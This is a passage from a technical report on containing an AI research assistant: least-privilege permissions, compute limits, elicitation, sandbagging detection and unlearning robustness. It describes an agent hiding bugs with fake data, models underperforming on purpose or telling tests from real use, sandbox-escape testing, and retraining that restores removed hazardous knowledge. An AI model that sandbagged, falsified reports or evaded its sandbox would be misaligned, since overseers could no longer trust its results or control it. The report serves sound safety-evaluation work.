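Lemkin also alleged that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports. Narrower permissions would not have prevented this kind of dishonesty, because an agent needs to create data and write reports to do its job. The sycophancy assistant could likewise invent a result in its notes without touching a forbidden file. But it couldn't change the hidden test's record of the score, so people could check the notes against that record.

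### What restrictions cost in completed tasks

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurement. Staff of the company Accomplish AI ran the study, and the company paid for it. Each of 12 coding agents attempted the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, three times under each of three policies. The first policy gave the agents administrator rights and no restrictions. The second removed the administrator rights. The third also made most of the file system read-only and blocked all but about 205 approved internet domains. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered them when an action failed.

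| Agents and tasks | Success without restrictions | Success under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all 89 tasks | 71.9% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5, all 89 tasks | 82.0% | 74.9% |
| All 12 agents, 82 tasks still possible under the policy | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| All 12 agents, 50 tasks whose standard solution still works | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| All 12 agents, 32 tasks that need a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% |

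Under the strictest policy, all 12 agents cost more to run and their success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell a lot but its cost rose by only 16%, while Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and a 167% rise in cost. Some of the drop in success occurred because the policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible.

Most of the remaining loss was on tasks where the restrictions blocked the standard solution. The group can check for this problem before any agent starts. It could run the programs from a finished sycophancy experiment under the planned permissions and see which ones fail. If they all still work, the restrictions will probably cause little loss.

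On the 82 possible tasks, removing administrator rights lowered success from 72.5% to 66.9%, and the further restrictions lowered it only to 65.1%. Agents on the command line often use these rights to install software. The sycophancy group knows which training software its project needs, so the group can install it in advance and avoid much of this loss.

The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. On two of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's median cost roughly tripled under the restrictions, while its success rate stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 of the restricted runs on these tasks and found that nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code or finding substitute data. Substitute data is a particular risk in research because an experiment on the wrong data can run without errors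 and still give a misleading answer. It should help to tell the assistant what it can't reach and ask it to report missing files instead of replacing them.

Restrictions can also cause a scoring program to mark successful attempts as failures. In one task, all 36 restricted attempts were initially scored as failures because the program looked for a tool in a folder where the agents could no longer write. When the researchers changed the program to accept the tool in the agents' own workspace, the success rate rose to 80.6%. A group whose assistant fails under new permissions should check the scoring before relaxing those permissions.

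The drawbacks of other systems vary widely. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAgent, which enforces security rules on an agent's actions and matched the success rate of an unprotected agent. In the same comparison, the success rate of an earlier system, IsolateGPT, was up to 34% lower, and it wrongly blocked up to 20% of harmless actions on tasks that needed several tools. Davidovich and colleagues cite another system, CaMeL, which lowered the success rate by several points and used 2.8 times as many tokens. These drawbacks therefore seem to come largely from a system's design, not from least privilege itself. However, the figures come from different tests, and a system with few drawbacks is still no use if it lets attacks through. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of their restrictions, not whether they improved safety.

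Developers can also train an agent to use less access. Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to do this in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, and the share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. This training changes what the agent tends to do but doesn't limit what it can do, and Tu and Tu say it doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxing.

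### Narrower permissions for each task

The assistant often doesn't need a permission for the whole project. It needs the papers when it plans an experiment and the GPU when it runs one, but rarely both at once.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) compared ways of limiting agents' permissions, using office tasks from an invented company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks to predict which permissions a task needs, then tested it on another 100. Exposure was the number of permissions an agent held, weighted by risk, and the baseline agent held all 15. Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced exposure by 27.9%. Also applying the model's predictions increased the reduction to 84.4%.

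However, 21% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, cut this to 11% but granted more unnecessary permissions. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and grant permissions with at least 90% precision. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. No agent carried out the tasks, so the study doesn't show how many of those missing a permission an agent could have finished another way.

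The sycophancy group has an easier job because it has only a few kinds of task and can write the permissions for each by hand. It can also grant the riskiest permissions for only a short time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to describe an agent that pays for access by the minute. To repair some code, the agent first pays a low price to read it, then holds write access for six minutes while it makes the repair. The whole task costs 93 units. Requesting 20 minutes of both read and write access at the start would have cost 240 units and given the agent write access for more than three times as long.

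To find out which permissions a task needs, the group could borrow a method from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*. Their program looks for malicious instructions in the rule files that coding agents read. It runs a task with all the permissions that a file requests, then restores the starting files and runs it again with one permission missing. If both results pass the same tests, the task didn't need that permission. In one example, a file includes an instruction to upload an archive while renaming a function. The renaming still works when the sandbox blocks the upload, so the upload request is suspicious. The method caught all 314 malicious files in the test and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

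One success without a permission shows that the assistant can manage without it, but a single failure shows very little, because the medium sycophancy assistant fails 45% of its runs even with every permission. Five failures in a row would be stronger evidence that it needs the permission, since that would happen only about 2% of the time ($0.45^5$) if removing the permission made no difference. The group should also test the final set of permissions as a whole, because if the assistant can get the same file from either of two folders, it can do without either one but not both.

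### Context and memory

A model's context is the text it can use at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools. A short context makes long plans harder, because the model loses track of what it has done and why. This could hinder a harmful plan of hundreds of steps. It also hinders research, since an assistant that can't see its earlier experiments may repeat a failed one or miss a pattern across several results.

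Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sycophancy assistant has a context of 100,000 tokens, and its instructions and code take up 20,000. If each experiment produces 16,000 tokens of output, only five experiments fit in the context at a time. If the assistant instead writes a 400-token summary of each and saves the full output in a file, 200 summaries fit, and it can reopen any file when it needs the details. So notes can make up for most of the limits of a short context, though the assistant has to do some extra reading.

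For the same reason, a context limit does little to restrain an assistant that can write files. The assistant could keep a harmful plan in its notes as easily as a research plan. To block long plans, the group would have to restrict the notes too, which would hurt the research. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, seemed to make less progress on sycophancy without the forum where they shared their results.

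Summaries can omit details the assistant needs. A summary might record that an experiment failed but not that it used the wrong data, so the assistant abandons a good method. It might also leave out a safety instruction. The NCSC warns that important constraints can disappear when a long-running agent's scaffold compresses earlier context to make room, and it suggests repeating critical instructions. This is another reason to enforce the limits in the permission table outside the model, where they apply even if the assistant forgets them.

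Erasing the assistant's memory after each session would prevent it from building up plans or private information over several weeks, but it would start every session with no knowledge of earlier experiments. A reasonable compromise is for the group to keep a log with fixed entries for the method, the data, the score and any failure, and to delete the assistant's other notes when the session ends. The assistant can use the log in the next session, and people can read it easily.

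### Time, tokens, copies and computing power

Limits on computing power help most against the hazard of making AI more capable, which the group can't separate from its research. An assistant with one GPU can retrain a small model, but it can't train a leading one. Limits on time and tokens do more against long attacks. Government evaluators gave Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens per attempt to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts. The evaluators estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A much smaller token budget would rule out attempts on that scale, though not shorter attacks on easier targets.

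A limit on each run is not a limit on the project, because the total also depends on the number of copies and how often they start again:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \text{copies} \times \text{runs per copy} \times \text{hours per run} \times \text{GPUs per run}$$

If each run uses one GPU for ten hours, nine copies of the assistant that each complete 30 runs use $9 \times 30 \times 10 \times 1 = 2{,}700$ GPU-hours. The permission table therefore also limits total use, including by helper agents, to 400 GPU-hours. After that, which is enough for 40 full runs, a person has to decide whether to allow more.

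The assistant also needs enough time to do its work, as one of Rank and colleagues' agents was still improving at the ten-hour limit. Work can take longer under stricter permissions. In Davidovich and colleagues' study, successful runs took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens under the strictest policy than without restrictions. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. The group should therefore set the permissions first, then measure how long the work takes under them. If it bases the time limit on an unrestricted trial, it may reject an assistant that only needed more time.

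Budgets can make harmful actions slower or more expensive, but they can't rule them out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an agent that an attacker has hijacked to steal data. The price of access rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute as the agent makes more requests, but only a fixed limit on its access, which applies at any price, prevents the theft.

### Several limited systems together

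Limits on each assistant don't necessarily limit what several can do together. Suppose one assistant can read private conversations and another can use the internet, but neither can do both. If they share a folder, the first can leave a copy of the conversations there and the second can post it online. The group therefore has to consider the combined access of all assistants that can exchange information, including any helper agents they start.

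The same problem arises with knowledge. Someone could divide a harmful project into questions that each look harmless and put them to different assistants, or to the same one in separate sessions. Each answer might be safe by itself, and no assistant would see the whole project. The person who asked the questions could still put the answers together. In the notation used earlier, the danger condition should then apply to the whole set of systems, $M = \{m_1, \ldots, m_k\}$, as well as to each one:

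$$\max_{e \in E} C_d(M, e) < \delta_d \quad \text{for every } d \in D$$

This is much harder to test, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten assistants make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

Rules that stop an agent from holding certain permissions together are one possible answer, but they can be crude. Noyan tested such rules and found that they added no measurable protection when the model that predicted permissions was working. With that model switched off, the rules removed 11.5 to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. More detailed permissions might work better, since a rule could then forbid sending private data outside the company without forbidding ordinary email.

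The sycophancy group can avoid some of this by giving its assistants one shared budget, keeping the project's files separate from other projects' files, and routing everything that leaves the sandbox through a person. But it can't control what people ask other companies' models. If a user can get the missing piece from a public chatbot, the group's restrictions only ensure that its own assistants don't supply it.

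## Checking that the ceiling is real

The sycophancy assistant has now unlearned some biology and works in a sandbox. The group has to test both limits before relying on either. It can give the assistant hazardous tasks and count how many it completes. A high score shows that the assistant can still do hazardous work, but a low score is hard to interpret. The assistant may lack the skill, or it may have misread the prompt, lacked a tool, had too few attempts, refused, or underperformed on purpose.

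How much a failure tells the group depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group starts out thinking there is an even chance that the assistant has the skill. If the set-up is so poor that a capable model would fail 60% of the time, then after a failure the chance that the assistant has the skill is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 38\%$$

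If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model is capable to about 5%. Elicitation is meant to make failure by a capable model that rare.

### Seven checks in order

The table lists the checks roughly in order from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The check for refusals comes first because the later checks can't measure anything if the model refuses.

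| Check | What a score that stays low mostly rules out |
|---|---|
| A version without refusals | The model could do the task but declined |
| Good prompts and a good scaffold | It misunderstood the task or put its answer in the wrong format |
| Full tools | It knew what to do but had no means of doing it |
| Repeated attempts | It can succeed, but only occasionally |
| Larger token budgets | It ran out of room before finishing |
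| Expert help | It got stuck on one step that a knowledgeable user could have fixed |
| Fine-tuning on the tested skill | It has the skill but does not show it by default |

Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Opus 5 included a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the harmlessness safeguards removed. Anthropic also tested several snapshots from different points in training and reported the highest score on each test. The sycophancy group's open-weight model has been trained to refuse some requests, so the group would need to do some fine-tuning to remove the refusals. The group should also read the transcripts, because a model can do half a task and suggest that somebody else finish it, which a scoring program records as an ordinary failure.

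Prompts and scaffolds can make a large difference. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, cites research indicating that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The evaluator METR (2024) measured the effect of elicitation on GPT-4 using 195 agent tasks. The raw model succeeded on 5%, and OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had the agent choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but this further gain was small enough that it could be noise.

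This suggests that a competently post-trained model has less left to elicit than a raw one. But the experiment is old, and METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only in a limited way and expected that substantial room for improvement remained. Two of other people's scaffolds also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a group that uses whatever scaffold is available could easily underestimate the ceiling.

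Evaluators who try many prompts need separate tasks for choosing a prompt and for measuring the final score. Otherwise they may pick a prompt that works only on those particular tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists using the same tasks for both purposes among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. The guidance suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. It also warns that a model can run in a degraded state, especially when evaluators host it themselves, as the sycophancy group does. The group should first check that its copy roughly matches the developer's published scores.

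Testing what the weights can do requires giving the assistant tools that the permission table withholds, including administrator rights. Internet access is riskier because the model might look up the answers. The network recommends switching internet access off unless the task requires it.

Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

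$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time will usually look incapable in a single trial, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty trials. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to the same task. This helped on all five benchmarks where they studied it. On two, a broad exam of expert knowledge and a test of software engineering, it helped considerably more when the models were told whether each answer was right.

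Evaluators should give a model the feedback that an attacker would have. In an intrusion test, for example, they should tell the model after each attempt whether it succeeded.

Token budgets have become more important as models have improved. UK AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from one million to 10 million improved performance on a software engineering benchmark by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues gave models between 10 and 1,000 times the usual budgets and found that newer models usually reached higher scores at the top of the range, so evaluators who use a small fixed budget can miss progress from one generation to the next. The study used deliberately simple methods, so its scores are lower bounds too.

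Evaluators are more likely to skip expert help than any other check, because it takes people's time. Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. It did no expert red-teaming and no uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. But Anthropic also described getting the most scientific help out of a model as "a challenging and error-prone process even for expert researchers". A specialist can help in less time by fixing the step where the model got stuck, and evaluators can then see whether the model finishes the rest.

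The last check is to fine-tune the model on correct examples of the tested skill. If a handful of examples produces a large improvement, as it did after RMU, most of the skill was already there. With thousands of examples, the evaluators may be teaching the model something new, and the result then depends on how much training they count as elicitation. They should set that limit before they start.

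### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do during a test. Bengio and colleagues say that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. In an AI Security Institute experiment reported by Anthropic, Opus 5 could tell real usage data from a synthetic copy 95% of the time when asked, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. Being able to recognise a test removes one obstacle to sandbagging, though a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily sandbag on it.

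*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough trial of detection methods. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers measure the hidden ability. The other three were harmless but had odd habits. A blue team, which knew none of this, had to identify the sandbagging models.

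After 160 hours without training the models, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than random guessing.

| Method | What Taylor and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Revealed nothing suspicious in one sandbagging model, and cast suspicion on harmless ones |
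| Trying many prompts | Harmless models sometimes improved as much as sandbagging ones |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations | Pointed to one sandbagging model but not the other, and responded to harmless habits such as double negatives |
| Adding noise to the weights | Performance rose slightly more where models were sandbagging, but too inconsistently to rely on |
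| Training the model not to refuse | Brought out no hidden performance |
| Training on one correct demonstration of the task | Brought out the hidden performance of both sandbagging models, but sometimes improved harmless ones too |

One of the models the blue team accused was a copy, padded to look larger, of the small, harmless model it was using for comparison. The team had expected something more capable, so it found the model's ordinary mistakes suspicious. A group that expects its limited assistant to be weak could make the opposite error and accept a suspicious failure as normal.

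The earlier paper *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that ordinary models get worse as noise increases, while sandbagging models often get better first. But Taylor and colleagues saw a much weaker effect in their models than in models simply told to underperform. Another possible sign of sandbagging is a preference for certain answer positions in multiple-choice tests, though *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns against using it as the only indicator.

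Asking the model whether it is sandbagging is no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary open-weight model, falsely confessed on three, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six. Three other ordinary models made no false confessions, so how much an admission can be trusted depends on the model.

Anthropic searched for sandbagging in 850 transcripts from its tests of Opus 5. An AI grader scored 18 of them above the minimum for sandbagging or general strangeness. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to get extra points and declined to use it because that would be cheating. Anthropic concluded that sandbagging had not affected its results. This is some reassurance, but Taylor and colleagues' blue team also examined transcripts and found nothing wrong with a model that was hiding its abilities. That model had learned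 the behaviour directly from training, however. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might leave more evidence in its reasoning.

In practice, bringing out hidden performance deserves more effort than proving that a model is hiding it. The training used to bring it out has to cover the skill being tested. One of the sandbagging models underperformed only on hacking tasks, and training it on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. Training it on one hacking demonstration raised that score by about 35 percentage points, although the password that stopped the sandbagging had raised it by only 13. So the size of an improvement doesn't show how much a model was hiding.

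Nobody has shown that this works on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit, and both of the ones they tested came from the same base model. The technique also requires correct demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended research. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at ICML in 2026, addresses this second problem and finds that fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning can reliably bring out hidden performance even when the supervisor can't fully check the answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* points out that these models were also artificial, that the tasks were short, and that the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment.

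### When to stop

Evaluators can stop as soon as any method raises the score above the danger threshold. If the score stays below it, they need a rule for when to stop, since there is always another prompt to try.

Guidelines from METR (2024) base the stopping rule on the causes of the remaining failures. Some failures are spurious, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and have a small fix that would work on almost any task. Some are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, and have no obvious fix. Others are trade-offs, where a fix would help on this task but could do harm elsewhere. Evaluators should remove every spurious failure, or count the run as a success. They can stop once they have also dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing. They should then be able to state that they know of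 no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally a second team checks this by trying to find one.

METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this within a month. It called the guidelines reasoned guesses and acknowledged that evaluators who misclassify failures could end up with a ceiling that is too low or too high.

If the score is still rising at the largest token budget, McFadyen and colleagues argue, the evaluators have measured only part of what the model can do. A score that has leveled off is better evidence of a real ceiling, but a time limit or a cap on steps can also stop it from rising. The sycophancy group could keep doubling the budget until two doublings in a row produce no gain beyond noise, and check that no other limit ended the runs. If it runs out of money first, it should report its result as a lower bound.

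### A ceiling or a habit

The protein-design campaign shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. On short automated biology tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. It scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.22 for human experts. It also did slightly better at designing RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. But in the day-long campaign, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked, while one Opus 5 run delivered 17 unranked designs and the other delivered none.

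Anthropic used this result as evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model and did not cross CB-2, its threshold for models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on why Opus 5 failed.

There is a strong case that it was a habit. Opus 5 kept building elaborate checks of its own work instead of producing designs, and the run that delivered nothing was silent for its last eight hours. METR's guidelines classify as a trade-off a nearly identical failure, in which an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. They classify a failure as spurious if the agent switches to an easier version of the task with plenty of budget left. The other run did something similar when it stopped trying to keep its designs from binding to the near-identical second protein. A user might fix both problems by telling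 the model how much time remained and asking for a rough set of designs by the sixth hour.

On the other hand, knowing when to stop checking is part of research skill, and a model told to check less might deliver 30 bad designs. Anthropic saw the same behaviour in several other tasks, and the two Opus 5 runs failed in similar ways at different effort settings. The RNA test also showed a possible difference. When the models had eight graded reports from earlier attempts and 24 hours to improve on them, Opus 5 fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on all but one measure.

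Three runs are too few to tell which explanation is right. If each run had an even chance of finishing, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the Mythos 5 run succeeded and both Opus 5 runs failed. The Opus 5 runs also used an early version of the model. Someone could test this by repeating the campaign several times with reminders of the time, a limit on checking and a specialist who looks in every few hours. If Opus 5 still failed, that would suggest the ceiling is real.

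Until then, a safety assessment should treat the failure as fixable, because an attacker would be the person most motivated to fix it. The failure shows that the early version of Opus 5 was unreliable when left alone for a day, which matters for harms the model could cause without human help, but it shows much less about what the model could do with a competent user's help.

### Tests that no longer rule anything out

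A rule-out test, like the stand-in tasks in an inability argument, is informative only if the assistant fails it after proper elicitation. A pass shows little, because the task may be only a small part of what the dangerous capability requires.

Anthropic's research tasks are no longer useful for checking a capability ceiling, since Opus 5 missed the standard on only two. Its compiler passed 80.9% of the complex tests, short of the required 90%, and its forecasting error was 5.68, above the required maximum of 5.3. The older and generally weaker Opus 4.7 had met the forecasting standard with an error of 4.78. So even these two failures are poor evidence that Opus 5 lacks research ability.

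UK AISI has the same problem with its narrow hacking tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest ones, so the tests can't show at what task length the models become unreliable.

Making a task harder doesn't always make it hard enough. Anthropic made a harder version of a task in which the model speeds up language model training, starting from code that was already well optimised. Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold speed-up and Mythos 5 an eightfold one. The new version separates the two models, but it can't rule out anything for either of them because both are still far above the fourfold standard, which represents four to eight hours of human work.

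A test can also be too hard to be useful. If the sycophancy assistant fails every biology task, the group should give the same tasks to the model from before unlearning, with the same elicitation. If that version also fails everything, the test can't show that unlearning made any difference. METR likewise recommends trying the whole procedure on a model of known ability, and on a password-locked model to see whether the evaluators can elicit the locked capabilities without the password.

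### No success in 100 attempts

Suppose the evaluators have done all this well and the assistant still fails every one of 100 independent attempts. Its true success rate could be zero, but it doesn't have to be. The highest rate that would still produce 100 failures at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

For $n$ failures in a row, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$. The evaluators' 100 failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tries another 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

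This is a worst case. If the group had started out regarding every possible success rate as equally likely, its forecast would now be a $100/201$ chance, or about 50%, of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. That is still far too high for a serious harm.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the same broken tool spoils all 100, they provide no more evidence than one attempt. If the evaluators spread the 100 attempts over ten different tasks, they have only ten failures on each, so the success rate on any one task could be as high as 26%.

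### A safety margin for the sycophancy assistant

In the invented results given at the start, the assistant solved 46% of the computer intrusion tasks after fine-tuning, above the danger threshold of 40%. The group therefore no longer needs to test whether the assistant's weights are safe in this area. The group left the skill in place and now relies on the sandbox, so it has to test whether the assistant can escape it.

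Suppose a red team instructs the assistant to escape in 100 separate runs, and it never does. The project's budget allows 40 full runs. If the assistant tried to escape in all 40 and succeeded 3% of the time, the chance of at least one escape would be about 70%. Being 95% confident that the chance of an escape across those 40 runs is no more than 5% would require about 2,300 failed attempts. At ten GPU-hours each, those attempts would use 23,000 GPU-hours, compared with 400 for the whole project.

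A reasonable amount of testing can't by itself make the sandbox safe enough. The red team can shorten its runs by starting the assistant at the point where it tries to escape, but the group still needs its other layers of isolation, which should not share the sandbox's weaknesses.

For biology, the group can set a margin on the score itself. As an invented example, suppose the danger threshold is 20% and the group has 400 tasks in planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, of which it uses 300 for tuning and keeps 100 for the final test.

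The group first subtracts eight points to allow for elicitation methods that somebody may find later, which leaves 12%. The eight points are a rough guide based on what METR gained with better prompts, tools and choice of actions, though on another model and other tasks. The group then allows for chance by requiring the upper end of the Wilson interval to stay below 12%. Only the upper end matters, so $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

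| Successes in 100 held-out tasks | Upper limit on the true rate | Upper limit plus eight points | Below the 20% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6% | 16.6% | Yes |
| 6 | 11.2% | 19.2% | Yes |
| 7 | 12.4% | 20.4% | No |
| 12 | 18.4% | 26.4% | No |

A danger threshold of 20% thus becomes a working limit of 6%. This limit applies to the score from the best method the group found, including fine-tuning. If the group skipped fine-tuning, an allowance of eight points would be far too small, because fine-tuning on five examples once raised an unlearned model's biology score by more than 30 points. An allowance that large would exceed the 20% threshold, so even a model that scored zero would fail.

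The unlearned assistant could easily pass the check without fine-tuning and fail it after fine-tuning. The group should then report both ceilings. The higher one, measured after fine-tuning, means the group can't claim to have removed the biology from the weights. The lower one still describes what people could get from the assistant by prompting it, but the group can rely on that ceiling only while it controls who can retrain the model.

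## Testing whether the ceiling survives further training

The sycophancy assistant's biology ceiling is low only as long as its weights stay the same, and the group may want to change them by fine-tuning the assistant on records of finished experiments or training it to design better experiments. The group therefore needs to know how much further training the ceiling can withstand.

### Three ways a ceiling can rise

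*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious tampering, in which someone retrains the forbidden skill on purpose, from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its safeguards as a side effect. The 400 ordinary examples that undid much of Exclusive Unlearning weakened safeguards in this second way, as did the mathematics training that brought back biology after negative preference optimisation (NPO).

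A ceiling can also rise because the model gets better at everything. Claude Opus 5 became much better at hacking although Anthropic had not deliberately trained it to hack. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that fine-tuning a model for harmless skills, such as general science, can also produce hazardous ones. A test of only the facts that the group removed would miss this kind of change, because none of those facts has come back.

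### A test for each

The table gives a protocol for each route. The numbers are invented for the sycophancy assistant.

| | Deliberate retraining | Accidental revival | General improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 80% of the forget set mixed with ordinary text, then solved laboratory-planning tasks | The group's project records and, in a separate run, school mathematics | The research tasks the group plans to train on, with no biology |
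| Steps | Up to 3,000, with tests after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 | Three times the planned number | The full planned run, with a test after each quarter |
| Learning rates | $10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$ | The planned rate, a third of it and three times it | The planned rate |
| Computing power | 2,000 GPU-hours | 300 GPU-hours | 500 GPU-hours for testing, besides the training itself |
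| The ceiling is broken if | The model solves 7 or more of 100 held-out biology tasks | The same | The same, or the model passes the working limit in any other domain where the group relies on inability |

The limit of seven tasks comes from the safety margin in the previous section. When testing for accidental revival and general improvement, evaluators should try every elicitation method except training on biology, because the group relies on the ceiling measured without that training while it controls the weights.

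The ceiling will probably break under deliberate retraining, because retraining on five examples restored most of the biology knowledge in one model treated with representation misdirection (RMU). The test is still worth running because it shows how many training steps and GPU-hours an attacker would need.

The training settings can determine the result. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that too low a rate recovers nothing and too high a rate destroys the model. The optimiser, which is the rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights, mattered even more, and three of the five settings in the paper did not work as attacks. The strongest attack used the forget set and the retain set together. In the experiments in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), training never converged within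 510 steps at learning rates below $10^{-6}$ and became unstable above $3\times10^{-5}$. If the group gets its highest biology score at either end of its range, it should try rates beyond that end.

The deliberate test should count only versions of the model that keep at least 90% of their general ability. Hossain and colleagues apply a similar limit, because a damaged model may comply with harmful requests without being able to give useful help. They run 40 trials with different training settings for each combination of model and attack, and report the most harmful result within the limit.

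A smaller test is enough for choosing between unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes one that uses 50 documents, at most 500 training steps and a single learning rate. The test can rank the models because they all get the same treatment. But it can't show that any of them is robust, since a stronger attack would recover more of the removed knowledge from all of them.

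### Relearning and learning anew

Retraining a model on biology also teaches it biology, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that the old knowledge survived. To distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning, evaluators can give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge and see how much faster the model that underwent unlearning improves.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a convenient scale for recovery:

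$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\text{full}} - p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the score just after unlearning, $p_t$ is the score after $t$ steps of retraining, and $p_{\text{full}}$ is the score before unlearning. A value of 0 means retraining has recovered none of the lost score, and 1 means it has recovered all of it.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 65% on biology questions before unlearning, 26% after it, and 58% after 200 steps of retraining. Its recovery is $(58-26)/(65-26)$, or 0.82. A model that never learned the subject goes from 25% to 34% with the same training. So about 9 points of the unlearned model's 32-point gain are what any similar model would have learned from the data, and the other 23 suggest that much of the old knowledge was still in the weights.

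This comparison shows whether unlearning removed the knowledge, but not whether the model is safe. If an attacker can push the model past the danger threshold with further training, the model is dangerous whether that training recovered the old biology knowledge or taught it afresh.

The sycophancy group has no version of its assistant that was trained without any virology. It can get some of the same information from Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) retrains on 80% of the forget set and tests on the other 20%. For hazardous subjects, it retrains for up to 100 passes through the data and reports the highest smoothed score, because some runs get worse if they go on too long.

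The group could also try the test first on the small filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. It would use unlearning to remove biology knowledge from the unfiltered model, then retrain both models. If the test can't distinguish the two, it probably won't be informative about the assistant.

### Why a low score predicts so little

Unlearning methods mostly change what a model produces now. How quickly the model learns something later depends on the gradient, which determines how strongly new data will change each weight. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's current output and its speed of later learning can change independently.

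They consider an attacker who takes one small training step on forbidden material, and prove that the forbidden score $S$ then rises by at most

$$\Delta S \le \eta\, L\, \lVert \Pi g_a \rVert + O(\eta^2)$$

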